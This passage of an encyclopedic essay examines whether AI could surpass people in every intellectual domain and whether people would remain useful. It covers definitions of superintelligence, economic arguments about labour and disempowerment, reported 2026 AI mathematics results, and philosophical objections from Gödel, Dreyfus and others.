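# Whether AI could surpass people in every intellectual domain, and whether people would stay useful

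## The scenario and what it means to be useful

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some kinds of intellectual work better than any person. If that trend goes far enough, it will lead to a scenario in which AI systems surpass people in every intellectual domain, meaning every field of work that people do mainly by thinking, such as mathematics, law, medical diagnosis and writing. Physical work, such as laying bricks or bathing a patient, is a separate matter. Researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether the scenario will happen, and even those who think it will disagree about whether people would still be useful. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "better" and "useful" in several senses.

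### Better than whom, and at what price

The strong version of the scenario goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also briefly raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. Good thought that until the machine arrived, the best intellectual work might come from people and computers in very close partnership.

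Good's standard is the cleverest individual. Other writers set lower standards. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises a framework by Morris and colleagues that grades a system by the share of people it outperforms at a task: above half is "competent", above 90% "expert", above 99% "virtuoso", and above everyone "superhuman". The framework treats breadth separately. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. That is a weaker standard than the economic one, under which AGI can do all the economically useful tasks that people do, because an AI that matched the median person at tax law would still be much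 worse at it than a good tax lawyer.

The bar can also be set higher than Good set it. A survey question by Etzioni, quoted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), described superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". But the best brains seldom work alone, and a machine could outperform every individual physicist and still achieve less than physicists do together. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* therefore reserves the word for AI that can do what no group of people could. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and takes at most a tenth of the time. These hypothetical experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence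 to solve the problem for them, and nothing could ever outperform them.

All these definitions compare AI with people. Whether people still add anything depends on a different comparison, between AI working alone and AI working with people. Genewein and colleagues consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which counts a system as superintelligent once it performs virtually the same with a large group of people as without them. They think this may be much harder to meet, since people who use AI could keep adding something even when the AI is far above human level. They decline to adopt the definition, partly because it makes it easy to overlook that someone would still have to use the system to get results that people find worthwhile, even if people could contribute no thinking. The caveat is fair, but it secures less for people than it seems to, because they could be needed as users while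 contributing none of the thinking.

Whether people stay useful also depends on price. An AI that drafted better contracts than any lawyer, but at ten times the fee, would leave most lawyers in work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and included price in its definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine counts even if nobody uses it. It also asked them to disregard aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member. That makes sense in a forecast of technology, but it excludes some of the work that people might keep. When the survey asked about all occupations instead of all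 tasks, the forecast date for a 50% chance of automation was about seventy years later.

Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their account, that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing power today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They add that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, in which case AI could be better than people at some work for years before it was cheaper.

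### Four senses of "useful"

A person can be useful in several senses. Someone may be willing to pay for their work. Their work may improve a result, whether or not they are paid, as when a volunteer corrects an error in an encyclopedia. Other people may require or want their involvement whatever its quality. For example, a defendant has a right to a jury of human beings, and a child wants a parent at the school play even if a substitute would be more attentive. A person's effort may also serve their own ends, as when they practice the violin to learn it.

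In ordinary life these four usually go together, which is why one word covers them all, but they can occur separately. Suppose the law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis that an AI makes, and the AI is right so much more often that the doctor's corrections do more harm than good. The hospital pays the doctor and the law requires the signature, but patients would do better without the doctor's review. Conversely, someone who looks after an elderly neighbour may improve the neighbour's life and earn nothing. The claims that people will stay involved, that they will make a difference, and that they will make a living are easily confused, but each needs its own argument.

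The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what would be left for people to do if AI went well, and mainly about effort for one's own ends. In a review, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two losses. "Shallow redundancy" is the loss of jobs, when machines do virtually all occupational work and people need a culture of leisure to replace it. "Deep redundancy" is the loss of any practical reason for effort, which Bostrom calls a "post-instrumental" condition. Today a person rich enough never to work must still exercise to get fit and study to learn. Under deep redundancy, nanobots would condition the body during sleep and AI-directed brain editing would install new knowledge, so exercise and study would achieve nothing that these shortcuts could not.

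Deep redundancy requires much more than AI that surpasses people at intellectual work. An AI could outdo every mathematician and still be unable to put calculus into somebody's head, so the learner would have to do the exercises. For the extreme case, Bostrom proposes what he calls artificial purpose. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he gave the example of golf, where players adopt an arbitrary goal and a rule that they may move the ball only with a club. No machine can reach such a goal for a player, because playing is part of the goal.

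### Why the answer matters

Most people earn their living by working. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put labour's share of US gross domestic product at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70%. Wages pay for much of that spending. They argue that if AI replaces human labour, money will by default stop going mainly to workers, and people will depend on owning capital, on government redistribution or on a universal basic income. People might still be richer than they are now, but they might also struggle to afford necessities if AI systems outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials.

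Work also gives people a reason to get up. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that many people take pride in being a breadwinner or contributing to society, and he compared the things people have to do to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He is optimistic that pleasure, appreciating beauty and freely chosen activities could fill a life without such obligations. Hammerton is less sure, because showing that such a life has compensations does not show that they outweigh the loss. Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, under which a meaningful life has to produce some value in the world, and a person whose every effort is redundant cannot do that.

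The political stake gets less attention and may be the largest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people both because people openly steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need human labour and thought to function. They see public schooling and wider political rights as partly a response to states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and automated its police would lose most of these reasons to take its citizens into account.

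Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar case more bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse*. They write that powerful actors care about ordinary people because those people bring a return through taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the return. Drago and Laine compare the result to rentier states, which get more of their income from oil or minerals than from taxing their citizens' work, and which often neglect those citizens. They use the comparison to answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers. Even if parents do, the state would have lost its incentive to fund the schools.

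The evidence from rentier states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain what rulers provide by the threats those rulers see to their own survival in power. Norway, which Drago and Laine give as the good case, spreads its oil wealth widely. A state that does not need its people's work is thus free to neglect them, but it may not do so, and much depends on what other hold they have over it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws a practical conclusion: governments should tax AI use now, while they still have an incentive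 to. (The same paper lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with Eibl and Hertog's figures.)

Others doubt that the leverage would disappear. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that speeds the decline. Jedlička argues that people who see their position slipping organise and resist, and finds a forecast without that conflict implausible. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice and drafting and as AI-equipped security forces head off protest. The main question is whether formal rights survive once those in power gain nothing by honouring them. History offers few tests of this,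 since every state so far has needed at least some of its people. Resistance would probably work best early, while strikes and refusals to serve still cause disruption. Timing matters for income too, because a government can replace lost wages with payments, but people without leverage have no sure way to keep the payments coming.

### Some economic terms

A restaurant kitchen can illustrate the economic terms that recur in the debate. Suppose the chef cooks better and washes dishes faster than the kitchen porter. The chef then has an absolute advantage in both tasks, which means being able to do them better, or with fewer inputs, than someone else. That does not settle who should wash the dishes, because the chef can't cook while washing them. The value of the dinners that go uncooked is the opportunity cost of the chef's washing-up, meaning the value of the best alternative given up. The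 porter, who cooks badly, gives up very little by washing dishes and so has a comparative advantage in that task. AI also has opportunity costs, because chips and energy are limited at any moment and compute used for one job is unavailable for another.

A tool can complement a person's work by making each hour of it worth more, as a sharper knife does for a chef, or substitute for that work, as a dishwashing machine does for a kitchen porter. The calculator did both, replacing arithmetic by hand and making people who knew what to calculate more productive. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show what they think is new about AI, which can increasingly do both the calculation and the reasoning about when and how to apply it.

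### The main positions

Some people think AI will surpass humans in every intellectual domain, including those that now look safest. Opponents of this view hold that some intellectual work will stay beyond machines no matter how much compute they have. Others expect human curiosity to keep leading people to questions that AI would not think to ask. Defenders of human judgement argue that no matter how well AI predicts outcomes, someone must still work out how good or bad each one would be. The economic argument is that people could keep paid work even if AI did everything better, because compute is limited and some bottleneck tasks hold back the whole result however cheap the others become. Finally, some argue that people will want a human in certain roles, whatever machines can do.

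## The view that AI will surpass people in every intellectual domain

People who expect AI to surpass humans in every intellectual domain argue from the physical nature of the brain, the limits of human biology, the failure of earlier claims about what machines could not do, and what AI systems have recently done. The first two arguments concern whether AI could surpass humans, and the last two concern whether it will and how soon.

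### Brains are physical systems

The argument from physics is that a physical organ, the brain, does all human thinking, and that whatever one physical system does, another could in principle do. Some machine could therefore do any intellectual work that people can. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) takes this view in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* "because we are fundamentally machines, made out of atoms".

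Someone who thinks the mind is partly non-physical will reject the first premise. Objections to the second are more technical. One of them, that brains do something no digital computer can, is also an argument for fixed limits on machines. The argument partly avoids this objection because the other physical system need not be a digital computer. But a conclusion about some conceivable machine is only weak evidence about the computers that AI companies are building.

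Something that is possible in principle can also be very hard to build. Knowing that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion did not give engineers a fusion power station. The brain looks like a more encouraging example to work from. Newman notes that it uses a fraction of a laptop's power and starts from the information in human DNA, which is well under one gigabyte. That figure leaves out the years of experience a brain needs, but it suggests that the design is not impossibly complicated.

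The argument applies to every domain because it does not depend on the kind of work. But its conclusion is only that machines could match people. As Newman points out, human ability in some fields might be close to a limit that machines could reach but not exceed.

### Machines escape the limits of biology

The argument from human limits holds that thinkers do better with more memory, speed, time and help, and that biology restricts all of these for people but not for machines. Human brain size is limited partly because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles. When a mathematician dies after forty years of learning a field, a student has to start again from the basics. Engineers can copy a trained AI model along with everything it has learned.

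These advantages matter more in some tasks than in others. According to Newman, the processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. People and computers were much closer in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws. Today the free program Stockfish, running on a laptop, would easily beat any human player, but its lead is far smaller than a computer's lead in multiplication. In Newman's view, this is because chess rewards both the ability to check thousands of lines of play, which brains are not good at, and a feel for complex patterns, which they are reasonably good at.

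The view rests on the doubtful premise that more speed and memory bring better results in every domain. A child who has learned noughts and crosses properly never loses, even to a supercomputer. Newman considers whether science might have a similar ceiling. If the universe is too complex for anyone to predict how experiments will turn out, a planet-sized AI in the year 2900 might still have to proceed one laboratory trial at a time. Newman doubts that science has such a ceiling, because evolution shaped human brains for making simple tools and handling social life rather than for research, and because the occasional Einstein suggests that there is room to improve. The point about Einstein is a good one, since if physicists were close to a ceiling, the best of them would be about equally good, as competent players of noughts and crosses are. Slow experiments would also delay people as well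 as AI, and they would not stop an AI from choosing better experiments.

The undated essay *What's left for humans?* accepts that AI has built-in advantages, and gives the example of a self-driving car that knows every road, looks in all directions at once and never tires. But it makes an exception for work that depends on private knowledge, such as matchmaking, selling expensive houses and investing in start-ups, where the crucial facts circulate only among people who know one another. Insiders have an advantage in this work because they have access to those facts, which even a brilliant human outsider would lack. People could give AI that access by confiding in it, but until they do, AI would do such work worse than a well-connected person, however intelligent it was.

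### Earlier boundaries have failed

Economists once had a widely used account of what computers could not do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task "routine" if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if people don't understand its rules well enough to write them down. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a driver can turn across oncoming traffic without being able to list the rules for doing it. Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace people at routine work such as record-keeping and calculation, and to complement people who did nonroutine work such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others.

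This explained the past well. Autor and colleagues followed the tasks in American jobs from 1960 to 1998 and found that rapidly computerising industries moved away from routine work. Their model explains about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. They were careful about the future, writing that flexible and creative tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2017) points out that the formal models mostly left out this caveat and assumed that machines could not do nonroutine tasks at all.

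Medical diagnosis shows how machines came to do tasks that people can't put into rules. Dermatologists can't fully explain how they recognise a cancerous mole, so no programmer could write those rules. Susskind describes a 2017 system by Esteva and colleagues that used 129,450 past cases to judge from a photograph whether a skin discolouration was cancerous. It was as accurate as dermatologists, without anyone having to write down how they do it.

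In later papers Autor suggested that such systems infer the unspoken rules people follow, so the task was more routine than it had looked. Susskind replies that a machine's rules need not resemble human ones. Deep Blue, for example, evaluated 200 million chess positions a second, far more than Kasparov or any other person could. The disagreement bears on whether AI can surpass people or only copy them. A machine that could only infer human rules would tend to inherit human weaknesses, while one that finds its own rules may avoid them.

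Susskind later called the wider pattern "task encroachment", in which machines take over more and more human tasks, gradually and unpredictably but relentlessly, with no fixed line at which they must stop. If the process continued to its limit, machines would do every economically useful task more productively than people. This is a better starting assumption than a fixed boundary, as Susskind argues, but the history does not prove that the process runs to its limit. In the 2017 paper, Susskind replaced "routine" with "routinisable", meaning that someone can compose a routine for the task that a machine can follow. The new term avoids the old mistake but predicts very little, because it gives no way to tell in advance which tasks qualify.

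These failures were also less complete than a list of them suggests. Judging a photograph is only part of diagnosis, which also includes questioning the patient and deciding what to test for. Susskind notes that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper used city driving as an example of nonroutine work, but acknowledges that those early cars had little autonomy. In 2013, when two economists described waiting at tables as hard to automate, two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying, but the tablets could not bring food to the table. Predictions in the other direction have failed too. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. This history gives good reason to distrust anyone who says a task is safe from automation because people can't explain how they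 do it. It does not refute limits proposed on other grounds, and it is a poor guide to how quickly AI will advance.

### The record in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest recent evidence, because computers can check the answers. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, copying fit a century of continuous work into under four days. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of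 a proof.

In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had taken for granted. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem that asks whether some choice of true or false values for a set of variables can meet every condition in a list, where each condition offers three alternatives. It held that, in the worst case, the number of steps needed to solve the problem grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of *n*, the number of variables. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal version of its model Claude had found the core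 algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said it was no closer to being solved than a week earlier, and Anthropic wrote that Claude had failed to resolve it but had produced a related result in the attempt. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Williams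 (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution than OpenAI's, one that needs no outside force.

AI has also caught up quickly on tests that people designed to be hard for it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam tests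 reasoning across many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best score on the full set was 8%. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

People could already solve everything in ARC-AGI-3, so a perfect score there shows only that AI has caught up with them. A score of three-quarters on Humanity's Last Exam comes closer to showing superiority. Its questions are drawn from so many fields that it is hard to imagine one person doing as well, even after the careful preparation that Newman would allow. A specialist might still beat the AI on the questions from a single field.

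### What the results leave unmeasured

People can check a proof or an exam answer, but most intellectual work is harder to check. No program can certify that a company's strategy was wise or that a biography is fair. Newman thinks the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate. He wrote in early 2025 that the tasks people still did better were increasingly those that are hard to measure, such as running a company or raising a child.

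Even within mathematics, a correct proof is only part of the work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks show the proof is right but do not explain it. Alpöge released no paper for people to read, and the written proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. At ten pages an hour, a full-time reader would need about twelve years to finish it. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years. AI may well do much of that work, but so far its explanations have lagged behind its results. In August 2026, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled an old question in geometry. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that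 the accompanying paper, which was nearly 100 pages long and written using Claude, was "so poorly written".

A computer check also covers only the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof is still valid, but it does not show that the written proof is correct.

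It is also hard to tell from the results how much people contributed. According to Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres cites, Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis, whereas OpenAI got most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. The human share of the Navier–Stokes work is in dispute. Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. People also chose most of the famous problems, which raises the separate question of whether AI can find good ones. Companies announce their successes, but without a count of the problems on which the same systems failed, outsiders can't work out a success rate.

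### From most domains to every domain

AI has overtaken people in most of the domains where anyone has compared them, but this doesn't show that it will overtake them in the rest, because the compared domains aren't a random sample. Researchers test AI where they can score the answers, and training also works best there. The remaining domains lack the scorable answers that made the others easy for AI.

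Newman sees two ways to read the progress of language models. On one reading, their neural-network design produced a single leap in something like judgement, and engineers have since found ways to make more tasks resemble chess, where speed and memory compensate for weaker judgement. Progress could then stall for years at work such as corporate strategy. On the other reading, judgement itself keeps improving, and AI will come to do such work too. In February 2025, Newman could not tell which was right. The best result on an earlier ARC test had cost about $2,900 per puzzle, while Newman could usually see the key idea in five to ten seconds.

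Later results suggest that AI's judgement is improving steadily. Leading models' scores on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup rose from almost zero to 70% or more in eight months. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites via Quanta, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Speed alone would hardly have been enough to find it. But these problems have checkable answers, so the successes are weaker evidence of how AI will do at strategy or biography than of how it will do on the next hard theorem.

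Only the argument from physics supports a claim about every domain, and by itself it supports only the claim that AI could match people, not surpass them. Together with the argument from human limits, it makes a good case that machines can surpass people wherever human performance can be improved on and the machine can get the information it needs. A few domains may not meet those conditions, though probably none as broad as law or physics. Neither argument establishes when this would happen. The failure of earlier proposed limits on AI and the 2026 record suggest that AI will soon surpass people in many more domains, but they can't show that it will do so in all of them. One can therefore consistently be fairly sure that AI could surpass people in almost every domain and quite unsure that it will have done so by 2040.

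### Why forecasts differ by decades

The date when AI surpasses people in every intellectual domain depends on the slowest domain. Suppose there are twenty domains, and in each there is a 90% chance that AI will have surpassed people by 2040. If the domains are independent, the chance that AI will have surpassed people in all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a single advance would let AI surpass people in all of them at once, the chance stays near 90%. Two forecasters who agree about each domain can therefore be decades apart on when AI will surpass people in every domain, because they disagree about how closely the domains are linked.

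In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the forecasts changed greatly with the wording of the question. As quoted in the magazine Prospect, the researchers put "the chance of unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, if science continues unabated. They put the chance of all human occupations becoming fully automatable at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. The dates for occupations should therefore be no later than those for tasks.

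Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap. They asked about all occupations only after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. "Task" also suggests something short and well specified, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility and dealings with other people. The dates had also moved a lot since the previous survey, a year earlier, when they were 2060 for every task and 2164 for all occupations. The survey is useful evidence that researchers in 2023 took the scenario seriously, but a poor basis for planning around 2047 or 2116.

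The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when they expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This question is closer to the scenario of AI surpassing people in every intellectual domain, because it leaves out jobs such as bricklaying and nursing, but its bar is lower, since one professional in ten would still be above the 90th percentile. The dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, so allowing for the chance that it comes later, or never, would push them back. On the other hand, the panel answered before the Navier–Stokes, 3-SAT and Riemann results, and only weeks after ARC-AGI-3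 appeared with every leading model below 1%.

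## The view that some intellectual work is beyond machines

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people in every intellectual domain assume that it can. Some philosophers and scientists deny this. Their reasons include a theorem in logic, skills nobody can put into words, people's readiness to believe things before there is evidence, and the difficulty of learning to behave like a person. The physicist David Deutsch instead argues that people can understand anything a machine can.

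### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions and rules for deriving further statements that are precise enough for a computer to apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system that covers simple arithmetic can express a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the opposite of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

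The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that minds are not machines. A machine follows definite rules, so any statement of arithmetic it can produce as true is provable in a corresponding formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a G that the machine can't produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, which the machine can't do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans is impossible even in principle.

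An engineer could respond by adding G to the machine's assumptions, but Lucas points out that this makes a new machine with a new G. Programming the machine to add such statements automatically doesn't help, because the instruction to add them is one more rule, and the enlarged system has its own G. Alan Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replies that a person doesn't need to, because finding a fault in whichever machine somebody proposes is enough to refute the claim that it is a complete model of the mind.

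The weak step is the claim that people can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, a person would have to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but a system that captured everything a human mathematician could ever accept would be so complicated that it is hard to see how anyone could check its consistency. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are. They could not then write down the G that was supposed to set them apart.

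Lucas anticipated part of this. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct once they notice them, while an inconsistent system can prove anything. He also thought a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it to think at all. But having to assume consistency is different from knowing it. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking but turned out to contain a contradiction. It is also unclear why a machine couldn't use informal grounds if they are good enough for people.

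The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain uses some physical process that no digital computer can reproduce. If he is right, the argument from physics would not apply to digital computers. But his conclusion requires undiscovered physics, and few physicists or neuroscientists have accepted his suggestions about where to look for it.

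Lucas's argument supports only a limit on self-knowledge. If a person's mathematical ability is that of some machine, the person can't know both which machine it is and that it is consistent. This limit would not protect anyone's job. Lucas allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question they can't answer "rather niggling". He also allowed that engineers might one day build something complex enough to answer it. He would have called it a mind and not a machine, but the distinction would make little difference to an employer.

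### Skills that nobody can state

Economists' old distinction between routine and nonroutine work drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and has to turn more sharply the slower the bicycle is moving. Most cyclists can't state this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

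The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when AI programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. According to Dreyfus, beginners follow rules, but experts respond directly to the situation in front of them. Adding rules would not make a program expert, because it would need further rules to tell it when each rule applied, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out as relevant. Someone who hears a crash in the next room, for example, attends to it without needing a rule that ranks it above the colour of the wallpaper.

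Dreyfus was largely right about those programs, which did poorly outside narrow problems. But systems that learn from examples don't need anyone to state the rules, as the skin-cancer classifier showed. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that the central method of modern AI is supervised learning, in which a system adjusts itself until its outputs match the examples. It also suggests that AI may be a useful model of how people learn, despite profound differences between the two. If so, experts' inability to explain their skills is not evidence that machines can't acquire them.

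Dreyfus considered this reply in a new introduction to the book in 1992. He argued that examples alone don't settle which new cases count as similar to the old ones, and that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. This is a better argument than the one about rules, but Dreyfus underestimated how much of human life people have written down. Because people with bodies produced that writing, a model trained on enough of it can pick up much of what people treat as relevant without having a body itself.

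The argument still has force only for skills that leave no record. An experienced nurse may sense from a patient's colour, breathing and way of holding a cup that the patient is about to get worse. If the hospital records only pulse and blood pressure, a system that learns from its records can't learn what the nurse knows. But that limit would shift if the hospital installed a camera, so it depends on what people choose to record and share.

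### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

A system that learns from examples might be unable to go beyond them. Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), argue that AI makes predictions from past data, while people form theories about causes and sometimes keep them despite contrary data. They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Nearly all the astronomy in it would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and Ptolemy's calculations on that basis predicted the planets' movements well. The model would have treated Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun as a fringe belief. It would also have had no way to distinguish Copernicus's strange but correct idea from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's mistaken writings on astrology.

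Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly and that human flight was therefore impossible. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the time, also thought it impossible. When Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in public in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. Wilbur Wright, who had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible", succeeded with his brother a few weeks later.

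In Felin and Holweg's account, the belief led the brothers to a causal theory, according to which they had to solve three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They studied why earlier attempts had failed. Where LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, they looked at how birds hold their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel to test different wings and found that the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had overestimated lift. Most of the evidence that flight was possible did not exist until they went looking for it. (Curiosity, as a source of new data, is the basis of a separate argument for human usefulness.)

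Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example that turned out well, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. Lilienthal, for example, also believed in flight and died attempting it. Their concession is a large one, because showing that people have an advantage would require counting the stubborn beliefs that led nowhere as well as those that succeeded.

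The Wright brothers also didn't need to believe they would succeed to have a good reason to work on flight. If the chance of success was only 1%, but success would be worth a thousand times the cost of trying, the expected return was ten times the cost. Someone who accepted all of LeConte's evidence could therefore still sensibly build a wind tunnel. An AI system could make the same calculation. Causal reasoning doesn't have to remain a human speciality either. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) included causal models among the things AI researchers should aim to build into their systems.

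The thought experiment about 1633 also assumes that a model can only repeat the majority view in its training data. But AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, even though most of what computer scientists had written about it treated it as true. They could do this by reasoning alone, whereas Galileo needed a telescope. Felin and Holweg are right that a system with no way to observe or experiment can't settle questions that existing data leave open, but neither could a brilliant person locked in a library. This is a reason to give AI access to laboratories, and it doesn't show that AI would be worse than people at using them.

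### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, which a computer could carry out in principle. Their claim is that nobody could find the right program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

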